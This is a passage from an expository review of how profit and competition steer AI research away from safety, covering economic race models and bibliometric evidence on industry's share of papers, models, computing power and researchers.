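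Customers also need to be able to tell which system is more reliable. If they bear the damage but assume that each system has a 5.5% chance of failing, they will pay $83.5 million for the quick system and $73.5 million for the careful one. The company then picks the quick system again. Customers can prevent this by testing the systems for reliability.

A law that made the company pay for more than about 37% of the damage to outsiders would also make the careful system the more profitable choice. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If paying more than $100 million would bankrupt it, its expected payments are $10 million for the quick system and $1 million for the careful one. That leaves an expected profit of $90 million from the quick system and $89 million from the careful one, so the quick system is still slightly more profitable. Bankruptcy limits liability even more for a catastrophe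 that would cost far more than any company is worth.

The example so far assumes that the company has no rivals. If the careful system takes longer to build, and there is a 20% chance that a competitor takes the whole market in the meantime, the careful system's expected revenue falls from $87 million to just under $70 million. The company would then choose the quick system even though its own customers bear all the damage.

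### How rivals make quick projects more attractive

*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) illustrates this kind of race with an epidemic. The first invention is worth 10 if it is a vaccine and 6 if it is a drug. The second is worth half what it would have been worth if it had come first, because a partly vaccinated population needs less treatment, and good treatment makes vaccination less urgent. Inventing the vaccine first therefore creates 10 + 3 = 13 in total, and inventing the drug first creates 6 + 5 = 11. The paper assumes that inventors capture the full social value of their inventions, so the distortion does not come from customers undervaluing vaccines.

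Suppose the drug takes half as long to find as the vaccine, on average, and firms don't mind waiting for their money. A firm with no rivals will eventually earn both rewards, so it starts with the vaccine. If ten firms all start with the vaccine, each can expect a tenth of 13, or 1.3. But a firm that breaks away to work on the drug can expect about 1.43, because its chance of making the first discovery rises from 10% to 18% and its share of the second is small whatever it does. With these numbers, a firm gains by breaking away once there are more than three firms.

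Demand can therefore change the direction of research indirectly. When a field becomes more lucrative, more firms enter it, and the added competition makes quick projects more tempting, even if customers still consider the same project best. Bryan and colleagues add that non-profit rivals also intensify the race, so the effect is due more to competition than to commercial motives.

The paper tests the idea on Covid-19 research. Vaccines made up 46% of the treatments and vaccines that firms began developing before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020, but only 19% of those they began afterwards. Many of the later entrants had less relevant experience, which explains part of the change. But among firms that had already worked on both vaccines and drugs for infectious diseases, the share choosing vaccines also fell, from 76% to 51%. The paper estimates that 74%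 more firms would have worked on vaccines in the first half of 2020 if a planner had directed research for the public's benefit. Most of that gap exists because firms can't capture a vaccine's full value, but some remains when the paper assumes they can.

The evidence is useful because the analysis ends before large government vaccine subsidies could affect the results. But the size of the estimate depends on assumptions about how long each kind of product takes to develop. A vaccine was also widely expected from the start to be harder to develop and more valuable. Researchers disagree much more about which method of making AI safe fits that description.

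That disagreement makes a remedy harder to design. A subsidy for all research in a field attracts more firms and can make the distortion worse. Bryan and colleagues prefer subsidies for the difficult project alone, permission for rivals to work on it together, or a promise to pay the vaccine's original value even if a drug arrives first. All of these require the government to know which project to support. Bryan and Lemus argue more generally that a good policy must account for inventions that firms could have made but didn't. In an earlier abstract of their paper, which Marginal Revolution (2017) reprinted, they warn that common policies such as patents and prizes may do more harm than no policy.

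### When nobody yet knows which technology is dangerous

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models two rival designs for a general-purpose technology, either of which may turn out to be harmful, whereas everyone in the epidemic example knows what each project is worth. In each of two periods, a fixed pool of scientists chooses which design to work on, and firms in many industries then buy whichever design suits them better at the going price. Scientists share the revenue from the design they worked on. Unless the government intervenes, neither scientists nor buyers take account of harm to outsiders.

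Even without any harm, too many scientists usually work on the design that is ahead. Suppose eight scientists work on the leading design, where success is worth 100, and two work on the lagging one, where it is worth 40. The chance of success is 20% with one scientist, 30% with two, 60% with eight and 62% with nine. A scientist on the lagging design can expect half of 30% of 40, or 6. Moving to the leading design would bring a ninth of 62% of 100, or about 6.9, so the scientist moves. But the move adds only 2 to the expected value of the leading design and takes 4 from the lagging one. Gans gets this result in a model where scientists and buyers can switch freely, so research can be too concentrated even without lock-in.

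Gans finds that a government should not always spread research more evenly to guard against the leading design turning out to be dangerous. More research on that design might make it so useful that its benefits outweigh the harm. When each design has a 50% chance of being harmful, Gans can rule out that the market spreads research too evenly only if the harm is at least one and a half times the value of a single research advance. Below that level, the public interest may call for more concentration than the market produces.

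This argument assumes that the harm stays constant as the technology improves. Many people who worry about AI expect more capable systems to be able to do more damage. Gans acknowledges that if harm grows in proportion to quality, whether a technology is worth using no longer depends on how advanced it is. Further progress then cannot make a design worth using if its harm exceeds its benefits.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes this proportional growth its main assumption. Each industry in the model decides when to switch from an old, safe technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster, and people grow more confident that it won't with each year that passes without one. If a disaster comes, some industries will be unable to switch back. The paper gives language models in secondary schools as an example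 of a use that is hard to reverse. Firms choose the most profitable time to switch, but count only the part of the damage that they would bear.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, it would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the industries using the new technology would be unable to stop using it. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. Their formula implies that an industry where a disaster would do damage worth four times its annual output should wait about 40 years before switching. If its firms would bear only half of the damage, they will switch after about 29. When the new technology improves faster, adoption should be slower, because the potential damage also grows faster. At 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years, compared with about 40 at 2.6%. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that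 the right path depends on numbers about which there is "a huge amount of uncertainty".

Industries may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Disinformation made with AI could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so the platforms might be among the first to adopt AI. A single tax on all industries would slow adoption without correcting the order. A government could instead ban the most dangerous uses until the technology has proved fairly safe. But the model covers the use of a technology, not the choice of which one to develop, so it applies to research only if early sales affect which methods get more money.

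The two papers also differ on how people discover danger. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn simply by waiting, whereas in Gans's main model they learn by using the technology. If Gans is right, people learn much less from a long delay. He also considers the possibility that laboratory research can reveal harm, which would be a reason to do that research before adoption. Tests for dangerous capabilities are an attempt to learn this way.

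Gans ranks liability for harm first, followed by a tax, a ban on use and a ban on research. The tax applies only to a design already known to be harmful, while liability also makes the developers and users of an untested design consider what might go wrong. But he assumes that the harm is less than twice the value of one research advance, and says that more serious harm strengthens the case for bans. He also finds that liability works less well when the penalty cannot exceed what the technology earned. Both points weaken the case for relying on liability alone to prevent the catastrophes that worry AI safety researchers most.

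### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

Companies can also pursue the same goal with different amounts of care. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the split between speed and safety as a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to build AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays the firm. In the model, being first is enormously valuable, and a catastrophe would hurt every firm, whoever caused it.

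A simplified version of the race shows why having more firms means a smaller share for safety. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed, and the chance that its system is safe equals the share of its own budget that it spends on safety. A firm profits only if it wins and its system is safe. With two firms, each spends a third of its budget on speed and two-thirds on safety. If one of them moved a percentage point of its budget from safety to speed, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 50.7%, but its chance of being safe would fall from 66.7% to 65.7%. These changes almost cancel out, so the firm has no reason to move the money.

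With ten firms each spending a third of their budget on speed, moving the same amount from safety to speed raises a firm's chance of winning from 10% to 10.27%. In proportional terms, its chance of winning rises by 2.7% and its chance of being safe falls by 1.5%, so the firm gains by moving the money. The gain is larger than with two firms because one firm's extra spending adds proportionally less to the total spent on speed. All the firms keep moving money for this reason until safety's share of each budget has fallen from 67% to 53%. With three firms the share is 60%, so in this version most of the fall comes from the first few added rivals.

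Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, firms keep racing even though building AGI would, on average, leave the winner worse off than if nobody built it. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and there is a 60% chance of catastrophe whoever wins. Winning is then worth −20 on average, and losing is worth −60. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to build it, each would rather be the one who does. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that this is why some AI leaders warn about the technology while spending billions to develop it, and why they may sincerely want rules that bind everyone. A company might also ask for rules because they would burden its smaller rivals more.

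Raising the harm from a catastrophe from 100 to 200 does not change this choice. Winning is now worth −80 and losing −120, so winning is still better by 40. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models when companies will deploy AGI, also concludes that a catastrophe that would hit everyone equally does not deter any of them, however large it is. But this result depends on the risk being the same whoever wins. If a company can make its own system safer than its rivals', a larger catastrophe gives it more reason to do so.

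The effect of adding firms also depends on how the race is modeled. An earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), models a race in which players choose how far to pursue an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but additional ones make the players less reckless. Polborn's two models thus give opposite results, though both are reasonable descriptions of a race. Anyone who wants to limit the number of AI companies would need to know which one fits the industry better.

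### Policies that change the race

In the 2026 model, mergers can help because they leave fewer firms racing. Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it also lowers the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives, because firms can do more safety work alongside development. With too many firms, it raises that risk instead. A government that restricted computing power in an industry with few firms could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that it may be better to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

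A publicly funded project that put safety first could also improve the outcome, partly by encouraging private competitors to be more careful. A firm that convincingly committed to moving slowly could improve it too, because its rivals would then have less reason to hurry.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how to make such a commitment convincing. It quotes Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. In the model, two firms keep advancing a technology that becomes no safer, and may become more dangerous, as it improves. Each can stop for good and keep earning money from what it has already built. The race always ends at a limited level of technology if the risk eventually outweighs the gain from pulling ahead, each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and both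 know that the other is rational. A firm that stops at that point can be confident that its rival will see this and stop too.

If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, because the first to stop would fall behind for a long time before the other responded. The same can happen if each firm suspects that the other will never stop. Faster monitoring usually helps, but it also gives firms a reason to wait until they have seen their rival stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that the players could equally be countries, such as the United States and China. Replacing companies with government laboratories would therefore remove the influence of customers but not necessarily end the race, because governments would still fear coming second.

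### What the models leave out

Some ordinary business pressures could favour safety more than these models suggest. In the two-project example, the company would choose the careful system if a failure would lose it more than about $111 million in later sales, even though outsiders bear the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that firms count some of the damage as their own, which could include lost reputation and lawsuits, but do not explain what determines the amount. Gans models liability in detail but not reputation. None of the three innovation models includes buyers who test competing products for reliability.

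They also don't allow for safety research that improves the product. If the careful method made the system worth another $11 million to customers, the company would choose it even if it had no concern for outsiders. RLHF was safety research of this kind. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues exclude such research by treating money spent on safety as money not spent on speed. If some safety work also helps a company win customers, more competition could increase spending on that work while reducing spending on protections that customers don't notice.

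The models show that profit can steer research away from safety, and they show which way particular incentives push, but they do not establish how large the effect is in AI. *Distorted Innovation* combines results from several studies with rough estimates of harm to outsiders. It finds that the market may substantially distort research in industrial automation, health care and energy, but it gives no estimate for AI safety.

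*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates what safety would be worth to the public. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. Companies could capture only a small part of this benefit through sales. But we cannot infer from this value how much a given research project would reduce the risk, or how much more companies would spend on safety if their incentives were different.

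## Counts of papers, models, computing power and researchers

Profit can steer only the research that companies control. Several groups have measured this control by counting researchers, chips, models and papers. The best-known counts come from a 2023 article in *Science* by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, who summarise it in *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, published by Brookings.

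### The balance by the early 2020s

| Measure | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who joined companies | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at ten leading conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from companies | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Standard tests (out of 20) on which a company had the best model, alone or with a university | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

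In the life sciences, companies recruited only 30% to 40% of new PhDs over the same period. Computing power is harder to measure, so Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson used model size as a substitute. In 2021, the average company model for ImageNet, a test of image recognition, was 29 times larger than the average university model.

University researchers wanted more computing power than they could get. In Canada, academic demand for the graphics chips used to train AI models has risen 25-fold since 2013, and in recent years the national research computing service could meet only 20% of that demand. US federal agencies spent or planned to spend $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, about as much as Google spent on one laboratory, DeepMind, in 2019.

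Thompson, quoted in Eastwood's *Study*, says the imbalance matters more in AI than in medicine. Universities can look for new drug targets at a reasonable cost and leave the expensive clinical trials to companies. AI research is harder to divide this way because adding a new ability to a system like ChatGPT requires working with the entire model. A university may therefore be unable to test whether a promising safety method works at full scale.

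### What changed in 2012

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, tried to establish why the balance shifted. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences, covering AI and other subjects such as software engineering. In 2012, a neural network trained on graphics chips won the ImageNet contest, which they treat as the turning point. Few researchers had expected that result, and it suddenly made computing power much more valuable in AI but not in most other parts of computer science, so it works a little like an experiment.

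Ahmed and Wahed used generalised synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the deep learning shock of 2012. This technique uses data from conferences on other subjects to construct an artificial counterpart for the AI conferences, which matches their trend before 2012 and then continues without the shock. Suppose an AI conference and its counterpart both had 20 company papers a year before 2012, and later the real conference had 60 and the counterpart had 25. The estimated effect of deep learning would be 35 papers a year.

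On the real data, they estimate that large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than they otherwise would have. Universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more, those ranked 201st to 300th published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301st to 500th published 5 fewer. The estimate for companies could be too high if they moved researchers from other subjects into AI, because that would lower the twin's figure while raising the real one.

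Elite universities gained almost as much as the companies did, which customer demand alone doesn't easily explain. Ahmed and Wahed think the winners had better access to computing power. As evidence, they compare the papers' vocabulary and find that large firms write more about deep learning than universities do. But firms might do that because they own the chips or because deep learning improves their products, and the comparison can't show which.

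Deep learning's breakthrough also came from a university. Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto built the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) recount in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* that Hinton sold their startup to Google the next year and all three moved there. So academics demonstrated the method before companies spent heavily on it.

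### Models and chips since then

Companies built 90% of notable models in 2024, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, puts their share at 91.6% for 2025. Of the 95 notable models that year, companies built 87, companies and universities together built 5, and universities alone built 1. The list comes from Epoch AI, a research group that selects models by hand for reasons such as state-of-the-art results, historical importance or many citations. Since the best results often require the most computing power, the selection probably favours companies. The list is a fair guide to who builds the most capable systems, but it is a poor guide to who is trying out new ideas on a small scale.

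Developers with smaller budgets can sometimes get similar results. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches Grok 4, from the company xAI, on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers achieved this largely through careful selection and cleaning of training data.

Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year. Public capacity also grew, by about 1.8-fold a year, which would multiply it roughly 34-fold over six years.

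In 2019, governments and universities still owned most of the computing capacity, yet two years later companies built 96% of the largest models. Much of that capacity was in machines such as Summit, a US government supercomputer that scientists used for many kinds of research besides AI. Controlling AI research evidently requires both owning chips and deciding to use them for months on one enormous model, and companies were much more willing to make that decision.

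The share of AI computing power owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, whose data do not cover every owner. But these companies rent many of their chips to others, and Epoch AI also finds that the leading AI laboratories probably don't use most of the world's AI computing power, although their share may grow a lot within a few years. A university could rent the same chips, so its main problem is money. The planned National AI Research Resource, a US programme to give researchers computing power and data, had a proposed budget of $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, which is less than a third of what DeepMind cost Google in 2019.

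A chip being used to answer customers' questions can't be used for research at the same time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers use for research, for training and for running finished models. This breakdown is more relevant than the total for judging control over research.

### Researchers who leave universities

The flow of new PhDs into companies may have peaked. In the United States and Canada, the number of new AI PhDs rose 22% between 2022 and 2024, and Stanford HAI reports that all of the growth went to academia. Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* gives companies' share as 62.75% in 2024, down from a peak of 77% in 2022. These figures fit together if companies hired about the same number of people from a larger group, since 77% of 100 graduates and 63% of 122 are both about 77 people. (Stanford HAI's summary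 says that industry's share stayed flat, but it presumably means the number.)

Akcigit and colleagues followed the wider workforce by linking publications to US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. Industry employed 48% of them in 2001 and 68% in 2019. The records usefully include people who have stopped publishing, but the definitions are broad. "Industry" covers every employer outside higher education, including non-profit institutes, and someone who wrote one AI paper as a student and then became an ordinary programmer still counts as a researcher.

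Higher pay is an obvious reason for AI researchers to leave universities for industry. Between 2001 and 2021, the inflation-adjusted annual earnings of the top 1% of AI researchers rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. Most of the growth in these moves came from young researchers joining large, long-established firms.

Universities often lose the researchers they would most like to keep. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to measure the flow of researchers from universities to companies. A later study led by Jurowetzki, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, on Schneier on Security, reports a 2025 estimate that highly cited researchers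 about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move in the following year than those ten years in with average citations. That ratio compares two very different groups, so it exaggerates how unusual the typical researcher who leaves is.

Companies seem to use published papers to find these people. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied 18,000 authors who first submitted a paper to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. Because luck partly determines whether a borderline paper is accepted, they compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar referees' ratings, backgrounds and job histories. Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to one of six big technology firms by 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was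 largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. Among students, it appeared only for men, while acceptance made women more likely to get a tenure-track university job.

This gives ambitious students a reason to write the kind of paper that companies reward while they are still at university. Commercial demand could therefore influence academic research even when no company pays for it. Miserocchi and colleagues show only that papers at AI conferences lead to company jobs more often than papers in other parts of computer science, so we can't tell from their results whether a safety paper helps more or less than any other AI paper.

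Researchers publish much less after they move. Five years later, those who joined the six firms were publishing 57% fewer papers, and 46% fewer AI papers, than those who had taken permanent-track university jobs. Miserocchi and colleagues calculate that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing from the public record as a result. They warn that this figure is too high if people publish unusually often just before a move to get hired. Akcigit and colleagues find a 65% fall in publications after a permanent move, along with more than six times as many patents. The evidence on quality is mixed. Jurowetzki's later study found that researchers' work became less novel and less influential after the move, but Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the big firms produced a larger number of highly cited AI papers, though fewer in other fields.

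### Why companies' share of papers has fallen

Companies build nearly all the leading models, but their share of papers at top conferences has been falling. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has dropped noticeably since. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) covered 20,549 papers from two of those conferences and found that the share co-written by company and university researchers also peaked, around 2020 or 2021.

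Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched for company funders in the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten conferences. The share of papers that named one rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These percentages are low because company employees have little reason to acknowledge their own employer as a funder.

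It is easy to misread such figures by comparing shares that measure different things.

| What makes it an industry paper | Papers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges company funding (Gnewuch and Ruas) | Ten leading conferences, 2022 | 9% |
| Stanford HAI's classification by sector (Stanford HAI) | All AI publications, 2024 | 11.5% |
| Has at least one company author (Brookings) | Ten leading conferences, 2020 | 38% |
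| Involves industry researchers (Miserocchi and colleagues) | AI conferences | over 45% |

Companies' share of papers can fall even while the number they publish rises, if universities account for most of the recent growth in papers. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024.

Companies may also have moved their papers elsewhere. Gnewuch and Ruas point out that firms such as OpenAI publish mostly through their own channels, and that researchers can post papers online without submitting them to a conference. A partial test comes from *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026), which counted AI papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review. Papers written only by company authors rose from 729 in 2021 to 2,594 in 2025, and papers with both company and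 university authors rose from 2,528 to 7,441.

Maganur and Kejriwal could not classify about a third of the papers, so they checked 50 of the unclassified ones from each year by hand. If those samples are typical, the share of papers with a company author was about 35% in 2021 and 36% in 2025. Samples this small could miss a change of several percentage points either way, but the arXiv data show no sign of a large fall after 2021. This suggests that some of the fall at conferences reflects a change in where companies publish.

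Secrecy is probably part of the explanation too. Coakley and colleagues suggest that as AI has become more profitable, companies may have grown reluctant to publish the work closest to their products. Companies also disclose less about their models than they used to. In 2020, about as many notable models were released with their training code as without it, but in 2025 developers withheld the code for 80 of 95. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer reveal the size of several of their largest models or how much data they used. Stanford HAI warns that this makes it harder for outsiders to check companies' claims about safety. Companies probably withhold these details partly to protect a commercial lead, although some developers also worry that others could misuse them.

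Since 2018, the papers that companies do publish have generally documented their code, data and methods at least as well as university papers. Coakley and colleagues think this may be because companies now publish mainly work that no longer gives them an advantage. That would fit with growing secrecy, but companies' documentation began improving while their share of papers was still near its peak, so secrecy can't easily explain all of the improvement.

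Industry's count in Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year fell even more steeply, from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. That count must leave out papers that companies wrote with universities, because Google alone had authors on seven of the 2024 papers and Microsoft on five. Part of the drop may come from companies writing more of their most-cited papers with universities.

Counting papers is a poor way to measure control. A student can write a conference paper using a few rented chips, while a leading model may take hundreds of people and a data centre. Companies could publish nothing and still decide which models the rest of the field studies.

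### Influence through money and joint work

Companies might also steer university research by funding it or taking part in it. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Company money may help researchers do more influential work, or companies may choose to fund people who are already successful.

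Gnewuch and Ruas also describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular, because it cites other industry-funded papers more than it cites the rest. The difference is only about 2%, and some of it may arise simply because industry-funded papers tend to cite recent work, which includes more industry-funded papers.

Joint papers between universities and companies are less common than they would be if authors teamed up at random. Maganur and Kejriwal measure this with an index, which is the actual share of joint papers divided by the share that random teams of the same sizes would produce. Suppose three-quarters of authors work at universities, the rest work at companies, and every paper has four authors. Then 68% of random teams would include both kinds of author (1 − 0.75⁴ − 0.25⁴). If 34% of papers were joint, the index would be 0.5.

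The real index is well below 1 in every major subfield they examined. They see this as a sign of a continuing divide between companies and universities. But people mostly write papers with colleagues at their own institution, so authors from any two universities would also score below 1. The index would have to be compared with scores for pairs of universities before it could show an unusual barrier between the sectors.

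### From means to motives

The counts strongly support the claim that companies control the resources needed to build leading AI systems, even if universities still write most of the papers. Like many writers, Chesterman and Loy (2026) go further, arguing in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that profit increasingly shapes the incentives behind research as talent, computing power and data gather in a few firms. That may be true, but the concentration would look much the same if researchers had joined companies to satisfy their curiosity with bigger computers, or if larger models worked better and only companies could afford them.

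Chesterman and Loy's opening example shows that a company can control research without customer demand directing it. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the structures of proteins, a problem that had frustrated biochemists for half a century. DeepMind may have hoped to profit from the work eventually, but it does not seem to have been responding to what Google's customers wanted. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, contributed to at least nine Nobel Prizes. A rich company can give its scientists considerable freedom, especially when its main business is not under threat.

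Commercial demand still has a large indirect effect on AI research. Few investors would pay for salaries and chips on this scale without expecting revenue, which helps explain why the field is so large and why so much of the research happens inside companies. To show that demand also determines which methods researchers choose, we would need evidence that companies with similar resources but different customers make different choices, or that researchers change direction when their employer's market changes.

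Ahmed suggests one way that companies could influence the research of people they don't employ. Researchers often judge a new method by its score on a standard test, and companies now hold most of the best scores. Ahmed told Eastwood that "if industry benchmarks win," academic researchers are more likely to follow industry's lead than to try something different. A young researcher whose method is easier to understand but scores a little lower may struggle to publish it. Whether this happens often enough to matter for safety depends on which tests the field adopts, since researchers would have more reason to work on safety if their methods were scored on safe behaviour.

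## What industry and academic papers study

If commercial demand steers AI research, it should affect the subjects of published papers. Several teams have looked for this effect by comparing the subjects that companies and universities write about and how these change over time. Because there are hundreds of thousands of papers, software does most of the sorting, and the results depend heavily on how it classifies them.

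### How software sorts papers

The simplest tool is a keyword filter, which keeps every paper whose title or abstract contains a listed word. Anyone can repeat the search, but it can return irrelevant papers because many words have several meanings. Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, searched for work on the ethical and social effects of AI and found that "fairness" also matched a paper about WiFi networks. A filter also misses relevant papers that use none of the listed words.

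A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same abstracts, without needing a preset list of search terms. It describes each paper as a mixture of these groups, or topics, and researchers then decide what each topic means. This can reveal subjects that nobody thought to search for, but it sorts papers by vocabulary rather than purpose. A paper on fooling an image-recognition system and a paper on protecting one will probably end up under the same topic.

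Newer studies use a language model to classify each paper by its title and abstract, following written definitions. The model can usually distinguish "alignment" with human values from the alignment of two images. But the result depends largely on the definitions, and even a low error rate can badly distort the count of a rare subject. Suppose 50 of 10,000 papers are about safety, and the model wrongly accepts 1% of the others. Those errors add about 100 papers to the real 50, tripling the count.

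### Evidence that AI research has narrowed

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) made an early attempt to measure whether the field was concentrating on fewer ideas. They downloaded all 1.84 million articles posted on arXiv up to August 2020 and picked out those on AI. Their topic model found 750 topics, and they dropped 193 that were too generic or too hard to interpret.

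They then measured diversity in three ways. Suppose half of all papers are about recognising images and half are about recognising speech. A measure of balance depends only on the shares, so it would be the same if the second half were about proving theorems instead. The Rao-Stirling index multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them. If theorem proving is four times as far from image recognition as speech recognition is, replacing speech with theorems makes the score four times higher. Weitzman's measure depends only on the distances, so it would not change if theorem proving shrank from half of all papers to 1%.

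On the first two measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising from about 2017. Weitzman's measure rose earlier and then mostly levelled off. Klinger and colleagues got broadly similar results with another kind of topic model, with a different way of identifying AI papers, and with an equal number of papers from each year. Diversity declined in some of these versions but stagnated in most, so "narrowing" slightly overstates their findings.

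They also drew random samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, and those with a company author were less diverse on every measure. Companies wrote relatively more about advertising, recommendation systems and software for graphics chips, which are easy to connect to what technology companies sell. Universities wrote more about health, law and ethics. Companies also wrote relatively more about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an AI system. This research is relevant to safety, and buyers of AI systems have good reasons to want it.

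The difference between companies and universities is less certain when Klinger and colleagues compare 188 individual organisations, adjusting for how much each publishes. Companies' research is narrower in 15 of the 18 versions of this analysis, but the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level in only 5. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Google and Microsoft are among the narrowest organisations. The four universities often write papers with companies and may have picked up their interests. It is also possible that well-equipped researchers pursue the same promising methods wherever they work.

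Klinger and colleagues found that papers with a company author receive about twice as many citations as others, even after adjusting for topic. Companies could therefore influence what other researchers do without writing most of the papers. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and leave open whether working with a company changes what a university studies.

Klinger and colleagues argue that diversity works as insurance. Deep learning was out of fashion for decades before computers became fast enough for it, and the field benefited because a few people had kept working on it. If today's methods turn out to be too unreliable, researchers will need alternatives. But Klinger and colleagues concede that some diversity may be unhelpful, for example when academics stay with an older technique because they lack the equipment for a better one. A narrow field also has an advantage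 for safety research, because when nearly all leading models are transformers, a technique for understanding transformers is useful for nearly all of them.

### How a breakthrough attracts researchers

A field could also narrow because one method works much better than the others. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) give roughly this explanation in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, a study of 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. For each year, they picked out the ten most distinctive keywords in every abstract and measured how unequally papers used them.

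The measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few keywords dominate. For example, with four keywords, shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% give a Gini of 0.25, while shares of 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% give about 0.33. The real figure stayed near 0.26 for decades. In the eight years after 2017, when the transformer appeared, it rose to 0.33, a clear but not enormous increase.

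Over the same period, AI grew from 40% of computer science papers to more than 55%. Lu and colleagues also followed researchers who changed their main subject between AI, computer systems and theory. They found 918,862 such changes since 1990, 54% of them into AI.

Part of the narrowing may reflect this movement. If researchers leave many older subjects for AI, computer science as a whole will use fewer common keywords, even if AI itself remains varied. To study this, Lu and colleagues treat each noun as an idea, which counts as new when at least ten papers a year begin to use it and as lost when it falls out of regular use for three years. By this rough measure, AI has gained more new ideas and lost fewer old ones than the rest of computer science. But after each breakthrough, the number of new ideas rose sharply and then fell, and the number of ideas in use eventually dropped below the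 level their model predicted. The drop was small after the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition and much larger after the transformer. They see signs of another drop since 2022 but consider the period too short for a firm conclusion.

Lu and colleagues do not compare companies with universities or measure the effect of money, so jobs and funding could be part of what attracts people to a winning method. However, they found the same cycle in structural biology, first after cryo-electron microscopy, a technique for imaging frozen molecules, and again after AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Demand for AI products is therefore probably not needed to explain why researchers crowd around a breakthrough, though it may make the crowding worse.

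Studies also disagree somewhat about when the narrowing began. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorts AI papers into 150 topics and finds that inequality between topics fell until around 2012 and then rose. Klinger and colleagues found that diversity was still growing strongly between 2012 and 2017. The choice of papers and measures must explain some of the difference. By either account, the narrowing began before companies earned much from selling language models, although search and advertising were already very profitable.

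### The growth of safety papers

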